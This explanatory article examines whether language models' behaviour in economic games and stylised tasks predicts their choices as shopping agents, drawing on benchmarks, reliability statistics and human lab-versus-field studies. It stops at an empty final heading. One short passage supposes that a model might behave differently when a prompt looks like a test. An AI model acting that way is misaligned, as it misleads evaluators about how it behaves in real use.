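# Do language models' choices in economic games carry over to realistic tasks such as online shopping?

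## What is being compared when a game is set beside a shopping task?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. Researchers often study how these models make economic choices by giving them economic games, which are short decision tasks with stated payoffs and few possible actions. Each game is designed to isolate one feature of choice, such as generosity or caution. The term here includes tasks for a single person, such as choosing between lotteries. The same models now also work as shopping agents, which search a shop through software tools or a web browser and select or buy a product for a user. Whether results from the games hold for shopping agents is a question of carry-over, or transfer, which is the extent to which behaviour in one task predicts, or reappears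 in, another.

Some researchers run these games for what the answers suggest about people, and others run them to study the models. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, use models as stand-ins for people, much as an economist uses a toy model. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, study the models as economic agents in their own right. The second purpose is more relevant to shopping, because a model might buy well or badly whether or not it answers the games as a human would.

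The question matters in practice because companies already offer shopping agents. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, distinguish assistance, where the AI recommends products and the person chooses, from delegation, where the AI selects the product and the person only approves the purchase. Amazon's Rufus, which answers product questions and recommends alternatives, is an assistant. Meta's Muse can research a product and buy it once the user agrees, and Amazon's Buy for Me completes purchases from outside merchants. On 13 November 2026, OpenAI announced a way for its agents to pay, at first only for Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to OpenAI, 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and many already use it to research and compare products.

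AI agents still make few purchases on people's behalf. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier. AI recommendations contribute to more sales. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in 2025, about 2% of the company's total.

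In both arrangements the model has to fill in what the user leaves out. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, describe this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another without fully knowing, or fully sharing, the other's aims. The model infers what the user wants from the request, past conversations and any other information it has about them. When that information isn't enough, the model's own habits of choice, which the games are supposed to measure, can decide the purchase.

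### The games

Seven tasks recur in this research. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) used the first four below to compare AI models with people in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, and the rules given for those four are the ones they used.

- In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much of it to give to a second player, who has no say. Giving earns the first player nothing, so researchers read the gift as a measure of altruism.
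- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum and a responder either accepts it or turns it down, in which case both go without. The offer measures fairness (mixed with fear of a refusal), and the refusal measures how much a responder will give up to punish a mean offer.
- In the trust game, an investor passes any part of a sum to a banker, the experimenter triples that part, and the banker decides how much to send back. The amount passed is a measure of trust and the amount returned a measure of reciprocity, though fairness and altruism can affect both.
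- In the public goods game, each of four players divides an endowment between a private account and a common pool, and every player then receives half of what the pool holds. A dollar in the pool brings its contributor 50 cents and the group two dollars, so the game sets cooperation against free-riding.
- In the beauty contest, every player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. It is meant to isolate depth of strategic reasoning: a player who expects an average of 50 names 33, one who expects the others to do just that names 22, and the chain runs down to zero.
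- In a lottery choice, the chooser picks between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, or between two gambles. The choices show an attitude to risk: someone who takes $45 for certain over an even chance of $100 gives up $5 of expected value to avoid the gamble.
- In the budget-allocation task, the chooser divides a fixed budget between goods at stated prices, over many rounds in which the prices change. It tests whether the choices fit any stable set of preferences at all, whatever those preferences happen to be.

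The budget task has the most formal theory behind it. In the textbook model described by Reusens and colleagues, a consumer picks the quantities *x* that give the highest utility *U(x)* while satisfying *px* ≤ *a*, where *p* is prices and *a* is income. An experimenter can detect contradictory choices without knowing *U*. If a chooser takes bundle X in a round where bundle Y is affordable, then takes Y in a later round where X is cheaper than Y, no fixed ranking of bundles in which more is preferred to less can explain both choices.

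All seven tasks rely on revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people or models choose, not what they say. Economists trust such evidence more than surveys because, as Saxena and colleagues note, people's survey answers do not always match what they do. This advantage is smaller with a language model. A person in a dictator game typically gives away real money, but a model that writes "I give $30" gives up nothing, so its answer is something between an action and a statement.

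A task also does not always isolate what its designer meant to measure. In lottery choices, for example, people tend to be cautious with some gambles and bold with others, in what is called the fourfold pattern, and economists long took this as evidence about attitudes to risk. The economist Ryan Oprea found the same pattern in questions that looked like lotteries but involved no risk, and attributed it to how people cope with a complicated calculation. Horton and colleagues ran an expanded version of Oprea's questions on five language models, and the results gave some support to that explanation. So even a short question about a gamble may partly measure how well the chooser handles arithmetic.

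### A shopping agent at work

In a stylised task, a researcher might ask a model which of two blenders to buy for a user. The two-line question states that blender A costs $40 and has an average customer rating of 4.1 stars out of 5, while blender B costs $60 and has a rating of 4.6. The model faces one trade-off, price against quality, and can answer with a single letter.

In an online shop, the same two blenders might appear among three hundred others, and the user might type only "I need a blender". The agent first has to work out what the user wants, including whether there is a budget and whether the blender is for smoothies or hot soup. Visa (2026) built a benchmark to test this step, using customers who leave out much of what matters to them. For example, a customer who wants a television mentions a brand that a relative recommended, but gives the budget and the need for a set that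 suits gaming only if the agent asks. Across 15 such tasks, 22 models from 12 laboratories passed 57.2% of runs. The five models that uncovered the most hidden requirements averaged 70.2%, while the five that uncovered the fewest averaged 44.4%.

Next the agent searches. Its search terms and filters determine which of the three hundred products it sees, so a search for "blender" may miss blender B if the seller lists it as a "smoothie maker". The agent then opens some of the product pages, rarely all of them, and extracts price and quality. This takes judgment, since the $40 may leave out delivery and the 4.6 stars may be based on nine reviews. Only then can the agent compare A with B, which was the only step the two-line question required.

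After comparing products, the agent must decide when to stop searching. Another page might hold a better blender, and nothing in the shop shows when further searching is a waste. Sometimes the correct choice is to buy nothing, yet in Visa's tests 54% of the failed runs ended in a purchase. The last step is to buy, and current products involve the user in it. With ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). Some retailers also ban AI agents from their sites.

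### What a game supplies and a shop does not

A prompt can describe a complete game in half a page. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) studies a two-player game called matching pennies. Its prompt explains that the model and another participant will each pick one of two actions at the same moment, lists what both earn in dollars under all four combinations, and adds that the two will never meet again. The only unknown is what the other player will do. The blender question is just as complete, but the shopping task is less complete in four respects.

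| | Blenders as a two-line question | Blenders in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Both appear in the question | The agent sees only what its searches return |
| Payoffs | One price and one rating for each | Prices, delivery charges, reviews and return terms, spread over several pages |
| Actions | Answer A or B | Search, filter, open, go back, add to basket, buy, give up |
| Decisions | One | A chain, in which an early step can rule out the best product |

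Payoffs are perhaps the hardest of these to restore. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when an agent should buy without asking, starts from a purchase in which everything is favourable and changes selected details: the reviews disagree, the sale is final, the seller has no ratings, stock is low, the price exceeds the user's stated ceiling. A product priced at 12% of the budget may be a clearance item with an explanation or an unexplained bargain from an unrated seller, whereas in the two-line question a lower price is simply better.

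Stylised tasks still have an advantage, as Fish and colleagues point out, because researchers can calculate the best possible action and measure how far a model falls short of it. They contrast their own pricing task with a simulated vending-machine business, in which a model's profit is easy to count but no one can compute the most it could have earned. The same difficulty arises in a live shop, where stock and prices change by the hour. Researchers therefore use simulated shops, which are test copies of an online shop in which they control the products, prices, ratings and page layout. According to a summary in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026), these experiments have found that agents respond systematically to price, ratings and position on the page, and that models differ a good deal from one another.

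Many designs fall between the half-page game and the open shop, and they differ in two ways that are easily confused: story and procedure. Horton and colleagues changed the story by having models hire a dishwasher from a set of applicants who differed in experience and in the wage they asked for. This is the blender trade-off in another setting, but the models were given the applicants and did not have to look for them. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) also changes the procedure. The agent moves through a simulated grocery store with six categories on separate tabs, picks one of two products in each, reviews the basket and confirms, but it does almost no searching. A result that holds when tokens are replaced with groceries may therefore still fail when the agent has to find the groceries.

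### Tendency and competence

Suppose a model picks blender B in the two-line question. Neither answer is wrong, because the user hasn't said how much quality is worth to them. The choice shows a tendency, meaning how the model trades off goals when no single answer is correct. It also gives a rough measure of that tendency. B costs $20 more for an extra half star, so a model that considers only price and rating, and values every half star at the same dollar amount, treats a full star as worth at least $40.

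If the task also states that the user values each extra star at $50, it becomes a test of competence, meaning how well the model reaches a goal that someone has set for it. The extra half star is then worth $25, more than the $20 it costs, so B is the right answer. At $30 a star, the half star would be worth only $15, and the right answer would be A.

Fish and colleagues build their tests on this switch. In one test, they ask a model to choose, for a user, between $100 now and a larger sum later, and they vary the later sum and the delay. They measure the model's tendency as the interest rate implied by the point at which it starts choosing the later sum. They then repeat the question with an interest rate written into the prompt, so that every choice has a correct answer, and measure competence as the share the model gets right. They also score how consistent the choices are, because a model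 that answers at random still produces an average, but a meaningless one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates tendency from competence with a different method. It draws 500 random scenarios for each game so that different possible aims would lead the model to different actions.

There was little reason to doubt the models' competence in these stylised tasks. Of the 16 models that Fish and colleagues tested, released between 2024 and late 2025, all but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.90 out of 1. Visa's pass rate from November 2026 was much lower, at 57.2%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Visa passes a run only if the model uncovers every requirement and correctly decides whether to buy. Still, they suggest that researchers need to check competence again in shopping tasks, even if they can nearly take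 it for granted in short questions.

Without the check, the blender comparison can mislead. Suppose a model picks B in 80% of its answers to the two-line question. In the shop, it comes across B's page in only half of its runs and buys A in the rest. When it has seen both, it still picks B 80% of the time, so it buys B in 40% of all runs. Anyone who looks only at the final purchases will conclude that the model gives price more weight in the shop, even though it weighs price against quality the same way in both settings. The two figures can also match for a reason that has nothing to do with price or quality. If the shop lists B first and the model tends to buy the first acceptable product it opens, it may buy B in 80% of runs.

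## How can evaluators test whether behaviour carries over?

To test whether behaviour carries over, evaluators need to define what should stay the same between a question and a shop. Suppose three models pick the more expensive blender, B, in 80%, 60% and 40% of their answers to the two-line question, and buy it in 50%, 40% and 30% of their runs in the shop. The mean drops from 60% to 40%, so average behaviour has not carried over. The models' ranking has carried over, because they stay in the same order by how much they favour quality. A model's response to a change can also carry over. If a $10 rise in B's price lowers the first model's share of B choices by 20 percentage points in both settings, the model reacts to price in the same way, even though it picked B more often in the question before the rise.

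Which result needs to carry over from games to realistic tasks depends on how it will be used. A company choosing between models needs to know how they rank, and a seller setting a price needs to know how they respond to price changes. A user may need to know how often an agent will pay extra for quality.

### Four designs

Researchers can look for carry-over with four designs, shown here with the two blenders.

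| Design | With the blenders | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording test | Keep the prices and ratings, but list B first, name the user, or give B's price as "$20 more than A" | The choice follows the payoffs, not the wording | Whether the choice survives searching and reading |
| Prediction test | Estimate from simple questions what each model will pay for quality, then forecast its purchases | The simple task measures something that matters in the shop | Why a forecast fails, when it does |
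| Matched test | Offer the same two blenders in a question and in a simulated shop | The trade-off survives the move to that shop | Other products and other shops |
| Training test | Train a model on price-and-rating questions, then send it shopping | Learning one task changes behaviour in the other | Whether the habits of an untrained model carry over |

The rewording test takes the least effort. Fish and colleagues ran one on their question about money now or more money later, using 36 versions that each gave the user a different name. Across six models, the choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the implied interest rate, and the name for about 0.3%. That is reassuring, but changing a name is a mild rewording. In a harder test, evaluators present the same choice in a different story and check whether a rule fitted to the old descriptions predicts choices under the new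 one, as measures of portability do. The payoffs have to stay the same, so swapping the blenders for staplers would not be a clean rewording, because half a star may be worth less on a stapler. Failures are especially informative. If a model switches to A whenever A comes first, it has no stable trade-off between price and quality that could carry over to a shop.

Evaluators can test prediction across many models by checking whether those willing to pay most for quality when answering questions also pay most for it in the shop. They can also take one model, estimate how many dollars it would pay for an extra star in a product's rating, and use that estimate to forecast each purchase. Either way, they need to compare the forecast with a simple baseline. If most agents buy the cheaper product most of the time, always predicting the cheaper product will be right fairly often, and a forecast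 based on measured preferences is only useful if it does better.

A forecast may fail because the model weighs price differently in a shop, because one of the measurements was poor, or because the agent never saw the better product. A matched test can separate these explanations, particularly if researchers add the features of a shop one at a time. They might first put the two blenders in a product list, then on separate pages, then among three hundred others. If the model picks B at the same rate until it has to search, searching probably caused the change. However, a matched test that uses a single page layout can't detect how much the results vary with the design of the shop. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites a project on whether competition affects moral behaviour, which randomly assigned thousands of people to experiments designed by different research teams. The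 results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error.

Of the four tests, only the training test changes the model itself. It needs a control, ideally a copy of the model trained for as long on unrelated material, because any further training can shift a model's answers. If the trained model does better in a shop it was not trained on, researchers call this zero-shot transfer. The improvement might still come from a general skill, such as more careful arithmetic, rather than a shared way of weighing price against quality. A null result is also ambiguous, because short training may teach the model little beyond the format of the questions.

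### Telling a choice from a failure

All these designs compare scores, but a score can reflect a choice, a mistake or chance. Fish and colleagues designed *EconEvals* to distinguish between these. Its February 2026 version contains benchmarks, which have a best answer, and "litmus tests", which do not.

The benchmarks consist of three tasks in which a model works for 100 rounds in a small simulated business and has to discover how the business operates. The model uses software tools to look up past results and to act, and can leave notes for itself between rounds.

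- In procurement, the model receives a budget and a menu of deals, such as two units of one product and three of another for $2. It looks for the purchase plan that supports the most workers, without knowing how effective each product is. The number of workers supported is *f* = ∏ᵢ(Σⱼ *eⱼzⱼ*)^(1/*k*), where *zⱼ* is the quantity of product *j*, *eⱼ* is its hidden effectiveness, the sum runs over the products in category *i*, and *k* is the number of categories. Products in the same category can replace one another, but a plan that leaves out a whole category supports nobody. The score is the result of the model's best plan divided by that of the best possible plan.
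- In scheduling, the model assigns workers to tasks. Workers have hidden preferences over tasks, and tasks over workers. After each attempt the model learns of one or more pairs that would both rather have each other than their current match, and it tries to reach an assignment with no such pairs.
- In pricing, the model sets prices for up to ten products while demand drifts in a regular pattern. Its score is its profit over the last 50 rounds as a share of the most it could have earned.

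Procurement is the closest of the three to shopping, but the model is shown the whole menu and doesn't have to search.

The benchmarks tested eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, and newer ones generally scored higher. On the hardest versions, scores rose with release date by 41 percentage points a year in procurement, 50 in scheduling and 18 in pricing. GPT-4o scored 3.2 out of 100 on hard scheduling, while GPT-5 scored 90.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 99.6 on hard procurement.

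These results include a small test of whether competence carries over. Each task comes in three sizes, and whenever two models differed significantly at more than one size, the same model was ahead each time. The ranking changed between tasks, however, even though all three tasks were stylised and used the same kind of tools. For example, o4-mini came third in procurement, fifth in scheduling and sixth in pricing, which Fish and colleagues attribute to the heavier calculation in procurement.

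The litmus tests measure tendencies. Besides the choice between money now and money later, they test how a model trades off efficiency against equality. The model spends 30 rounds assigning jobs of different sizes to four workers. Pay depends on the size of the job, and the company earns more when its most productive workers get the largest jobs. The model's instructions are to maximise revenue and minimise differences in pay, with no weights for the two goals. Equalising pay costs the company roughly 30% of the highest possible revenue. A score of 0 means the model put equality first, and a score of 1 means it put efficiency first. A smaller third test measures whether models that set prices in the same market compete or collude.

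The competence check here gives the model only one of the two goals. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the model's scores across runs. Results from four of the 16 models show how these checks affect how a score should be interpreted.

| Model | Score (0 = equality, 1 = efficiency) | Competence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
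| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview could each reach either goal when asked, and each behaved much the same from run to run, so the gap between them looks like a real difference in what they chose. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much worse at reaching a single goal, so its score of 0.33 may partly reflect a failed attempt at something else. Claude 4.1 Opus was competent but erratic. Its runs all scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its average of 0.19 combines two quite different ways of doing the task.

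Fish and colleagues tested whether the efficiency score predicts anything outside the test by comparing it with a study in which Americans rated the political slant of models' answers. When they grouped models by developer, those that leaned towards equality also had the stronger slant towards the Democratic Party. A later study by OpenAI of its own models was consistent with this pattern, as GPT-5 showed less political bias than its predecessors and also scored higher on efficiency. This is a weak test of prediction because the first comparison includes only four developers and political slant is very different from shopping behaviour. Fish and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and claim only that the order of models may generalise. They do not take Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score of 0.69 to mean that it prefers efficiency in every setting, and they leave open whether an interest rate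 measured in one context holds in another.

Researchers keep the tasks stylised both to calculate the best action and to generate new and harder versions easily as models improve. They can also score every step from the underlying economic model, without paying people or trusting another language model to grade the answers. But a high score is evidence about the stylised task, and someone still has to test whether the result carries over to shopping.

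### How noise hides carry-over

Even when a tendency does carry over, the comparison can miss it. Suppose researchers score many models on a text question and again in a shop, then compute the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Each score is partly luck. In statistics, the reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between the models and not chance. Luck in one test has nothing to do with luck in the other, so it adds to the spread of the scores without adding to what they have in common, and the correlation shrinks:

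observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test one × reliability of test two)

If the true correlation is 0.8, the text question has a reliability of 0.9 and the shop test has a reliability of 0.4, the observed correlation would be 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A strong relationship would therefore look moderate. Even if behaviour carried over perfectly, the observed correlation would be only 0.6.

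Reliability in this sense differs from the reliability score in *EconEvals*, which measures how consistent one model is. A test can rank consistent models badly if they all behave so similarly that small amounts of luck decide the order. A rough calculation from the published efficiency scores gives a reliability of about 0.47 for a single run per model and about 0.94 for the average of the 18 runs that Fish and colleagues used. Much of that reliability depends on one unusual model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Without it, the figures fall to about 0.20 and 0.82.

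The obvious remedy is therefore to average repeated runs, which are easier to get from models than from people, because people remember what they did last time. If one run of the shop test has a reliability of 0.4, the average of ten independent runs has a reliability of about 0.87, and the observed correlation in the example rises from 0.48 to about 0.71. But shop runs are slower and more expensive than text questions, so researchers often repeat the shop test least, even though it is noisier.

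Evaluators can also divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, which turns 0.48 back into 0.8. This requires good estimates of reliability. If someone wrongly puts the shop test's reliability at 0.2 instead of 0.4, the corrected correlation comes out at 1.13, which is impossible. The formula also doesn't make up for having too few models. With 16 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.50 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the 0.48 in the example would not be clear evidence of carry-over. Finally, the formula assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated, which is false if both tests list the more expensive product first and some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

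Random choices pull an agent's average choice toward an even split and shrink its response to price. If an agent behaves as it did in the two-line question half the time and picks one of the two blenders at random otherwise, it chooses B 65% of the time instead of 80%, and a 20-point response to a higher price shrinks to 10 points. More runs would give more precise estimates of these smaller numbers but would not restore the original ones.

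### What experiments on people suggest

Economists have argued for two decades about whether people's behaviour in the same games predicts what they do elsewhere. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, gave five reasons for doubt: moral considerations, scrutiny, context, the stakes, and the selection of people who volunteer for experiments. They describe a person's utility as the sum of two parts,

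*U*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*),

where *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the strength of social norms and *s* the degree of scrutiny. *W* is the value of the money, and *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. A laboratory that raises scrutiny makes selfish choices more costly, so it should make people look more generous than they are elsewhere.

Levitt and List's main example comes from List's work with sports-card dealers. In a laboratory, dealers who received higher offers supplied better cards, as if to repay the buyer. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who did not know they were in an experiment. There, price and quality had little relation unless the buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back. The dealers' response to higher offers did not carry over, even within the same group of traders. Scrutiny also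 matters inside the laboratory. In one dictator game they describe, 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3 of $10, but only 12 of 77 did so when the experimenter could not tell who had given what.

The economist Colin Camerer replied in 2011. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024), a course essay on the dispute, he distinguished the scientific view that experiments are for finding general principles from the policy view that they should forecast behaviour in a particular setting. He also counted more than 20 studies in which laboratory and field results compared well, and two in which they did not. *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, a commentary on both sides, argues that for most laboratory studies only the direction of an effect needs to hold outside the laboratory. In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, Al-Ubaydli and List answered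 that strong conclusions would require more field experiments that connect the laboratory and the field. More recently, List has defended laboratory experiments, arguing that they estimate different quantities from field experiments and that economists need both.

This disagreement is partly about which kind of carry-over counts. Camerer's tally is compatible with a weak correlation between individuals, because an effect may have the same direction on average in two settings even if the most generous people in one are not the most generous in the other.

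In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested the second possibility. They recruited 363 people in London for three sessions in one week. In the second session, participants played seven games for real money: two versions each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and a public goods game. After the third session, they received £30 in cash, including plenty of small change, and left one at a time. Outside, a research assistant asked each participant for one of five things: help carrying boxes, the loan of a phone, or a donation to a children's charity, an environmental charity or the laboratory's own research.

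The researchers compared eight decisions from the games with six outcomes (the five situations and the donations pooled together). Only one of the 48 correlations was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. In most of their regressions, the games explained less than 7% of the variation in what people did outside the games. The game decisions correlated fairly well with one another, which suggests that players were not simply answering at random, but this consistency did not guarantee that the games would predict other behaviour.

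Noise may account for some of this result. Each situation involved only 44 to 73 people, and in some games the number was half that. With 50 people, a correlation below about 0.28 would usually go undetected. Each person also faced only one situation, once, and a single yes or no is an unreliable measure of helpfulness, particularly when 88% agree to carry the boxes. The wider literature gives slightly more evidence that behaviour carries over. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that a 2019 meta-analysis of such studies found an average correlation of 0.14, with 39.7% of the correlations significant.

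Wang and Navarro-Martinez then ran a matched test with people instead of language models. In the field situation, people in a university square were asked to donate to charity. The researchers changed the dictator game step by step to resemble this situation, and about 100 people played each version.

| Version of the dictator game | Correlation with donations in the square |
|---|---|
| Standard game, with another participant as recipient | 0.21 |
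| A charity as recipient | about 0.18 |
| The same, with money the player has earned | about 0.58 |
| The same, with a collector asking in person | 0.65 |

Nearly all of the gain came from having people give away money they had earned. Neither the charity by itself nor the last step made a significant difference. None of the changes improved predictions of a second behaviour, whether participants looked into volunteering after an email some weeks later. A game made more realistic may therefore predict only the situation it copies, and results from one simulated shop may not apply to shops in general.

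### Which of these reasons apply to models

Context matters for models' choices at least as much as for people's. Levitt and List point out that players bring associations that the experimenter does not control. The Orma, one of 15 small-scale societies in a study they cite, gave generously in a public goods game that they saw as similar to their own village collections for roads and schools. A language model's associations come from its training text, which includes a great deal of writing about the dictator game itself, and a shop page brings up different associations than the game does.

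Scrutiny works differently for models than for people. A model has no reputation to protect in the ordinary sense, but developers train models to give answers that people approve of. A question about splitting $10 also looks far more like a test than a shopping page that lists blenders does. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, the effect would be most visible in the short games.

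Stakes matter less, since the model gains and loses nothing in either setting, though the sums in the prompt can still affect its answers as part of the description. Self-selection is also largely removed, because researchers can give the same model both tasks. They have to check that it is the same model, as a commercial shopping agent may run on a different version with its own instructions and tools.

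The main reason not to apply the human correlations of 0.14 and 0.21 directly to shopping is that they concern generosity, where moral norms and observers have the most influence. When a choice has no moral side, such as between a stock fund and a bond fund, Levitt and List's model reduces to a calculation about money. Choosing between a $40 blender and a $60 one is closer to that case, so scrutiny and norms should affect it less. The restricted choices of a laboratory game are a more serious problem, which Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez list among the complications that Levitt and List raised. These restrictions are hard to avoid when testing a shopping agent, because a two-line question leaves out the search for products.

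## How consistent are models within the games themselves?

A tendency can carry over from a game to a shopping task only if the model shows it reliably within the game. Researchers check this by looking for contradictory choices when the wording is fixed, and by testing whether rewording the game changes the choices.

### Choices under fixed wording

The budget-allocation task is the strictest check for contradictions. Suppose someone spends $10 a week on apples and pears, and the two prices swap in the second week.

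| | Cost of 2 apples and 4 pears | Cost of 4 apples and 2 pears |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: apples $1, pears $2 | $10 (bought) | $8 |
| Week 2: apples $2, pears $1 | $8 | $10 (bought) |

Each week the chooser bought a different basket for $10 when the other cost $8. If the chooser prefers more fruit to less, the two purchases are inconsistent.

Economists call the rule against such contradictions the generalised axiom of revealed preference. It also covers chains of choices. If a chooser's purchases rank basket X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, the chooser must never buy Z when X costs less. The economist Sydney Afriat showed that choices obey this axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that an evaluator can therefore test a language model without knowing any right answers, and that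 if the model passes, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in this sense. But passing doesn't make the model's preferences good. For example, an agent that always spends the whole budget on the cheapest product passes, even if the user wanted quality.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It multiplies every budget by a fraction *e*, and counts a basket as rejected only if the chooser could have afforded it on the reduced budget. The index is the highest *e* at which no contradiction remains, so a fully consistent chooser scores 1. With *e* = 0.9, each $10 budget counts as $9, and the two weeks still conflict because the other basket costs only $8. At 0.8, the budget counts as $8, the other basket is no longer cheaper, and the conflict disappears. The chooser therefore scores 0.8, which economists read as wasting up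 to 20% of the budget by the chooser's own standards.

Andrews notes that the index can miss a conflict. If the rejected basket had cost exactly $10 in the first week, the choices would still conflict, but reducing the budgets by even a cent would remove the conflict, so the index would be 1. Drawing the prices at random makes such ties practically impossible.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT. In each of four versions, the model divided 100 points between two goods over 25 rounds with random prices. The goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and for another person, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers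 contradicted themselves.

| Average efficiency index | People, original wording | GPT-3.5, original wording | GPT-3.5, price per unit | GPT-3.5, 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or later | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or other | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat or tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, the model was more consistent than people in all four domains. Two small changes to the prompt removed this advantage. One gave prices as points per unit of a good instead of units per point. The other listed 11 ways of dividing the budget and asked for the best. People's scores also fell, but by less. When prices were in points per unit, the model almost stopped reacting to them in some domains. For the risky assets, the correlation between relative price and relative quantity went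 from −0.98 to −0.05.

Both changes make the task more like a shop, where a price tag shows the price per unit and a results page lists options. The near-perfect scores came from the less shop-like version. Chen and colleagues suspect that when the format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as those describing an even split. That can't fully explain the lower scores, because a chooser that always spends half its points on each good passes the test perfectly. Chen and colleagues also called for tests in more realistic settings, including supermarket shopping.

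### Order and strength of preference

The efficiency index shows whether choices conflict, but not what the chooser prefers or how strongly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured both in twelve models available in June 2026 that answer without reasoning first. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (how widely the return varies) of two investment portfolios, A and B, and the model replied with the letter of the one it chose.

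Before a language model writes anything, it assigns a score *u* to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*P*(A) = exp(*u*_A / *τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*uⱼ* / *τ*),

where *τ*, the temperature, sets how random the answers are. Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to describe people's choices, with utility in place of the score. They have to infer a person's utility from choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read the scores of seven models directly, because the developers of those models have published their weights. For five commercial models they estimated the scores from repeated answers.

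They then fitted a simple utility function, *V* = *μ* − *β*(*σ*² + *μ*²), where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* the standard deviation and *β* the model's aversion to risk. All twelve models were averse to risk, with *β* ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. This range is wide enough to reverse a choice between two investments. Suppose investment A has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and investment B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 35%. With a *β* of 0.003, *V* is 6.6 for A and 7.9 for B, so the model prefers B. With a *β* of 0.011, *V* is 2.9 for A and −3.1 for B, so the model prefers A. If a user doesn't mention risk, the model's choices will reflect its own aversion to risk, unless someone has trained it towards a different level.

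The models ranked their options fairly consistently. Every model always ranked a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk above a worse one. Preferences were also mostly transitive, meaning that a model that preferred X to Y and Y to Z also preferred X to Z. This held in more than 95% of cases for eleven of the models, and in 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The strength of preference was much less stable. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both A and B, which should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. They scored the result on an index where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds changed threefold. Seven of the twelve models scored below 0.6, and Gemma 4 scored 0.122. In the blender example, suppose a model picks B over A in 95% of its answers. After a worse blender, C, is added, it picks B in only 70% of the answers that name A or B. The model still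 prefers B, but the odds have fallen from 19 to 1 to about 2 to 1. If it had only slightly preferred B at first, the same shift in odds could have made it choose A.

Position in the list had a similar effect. When both letters stood for the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models chose one letter more than 95% of the time. That is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but Buchanan and Foster also swapped the order of different portfolios for the seven models with published weights. The models never picked the same position both times when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. They did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs that were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences. The blender question also involves a trade-off, so the order in which a shop lists its products might affect a model's choice.

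Changing the phrasing also changed the estimates of *β*. Given the same numbers in a compact table, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most cautious of the seven models to the least, as its *β* fell from 0.009 to 0.00015. Ministral 3 8B fell from 0.011 to 0.004. These two models had the weakest preferences of the twelve, while Gemma 4, which had the strongest, stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three phrasings. A ranking of the models by caution could therefore depend on which phrasing the evaluator used.

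### Personas and answer formats

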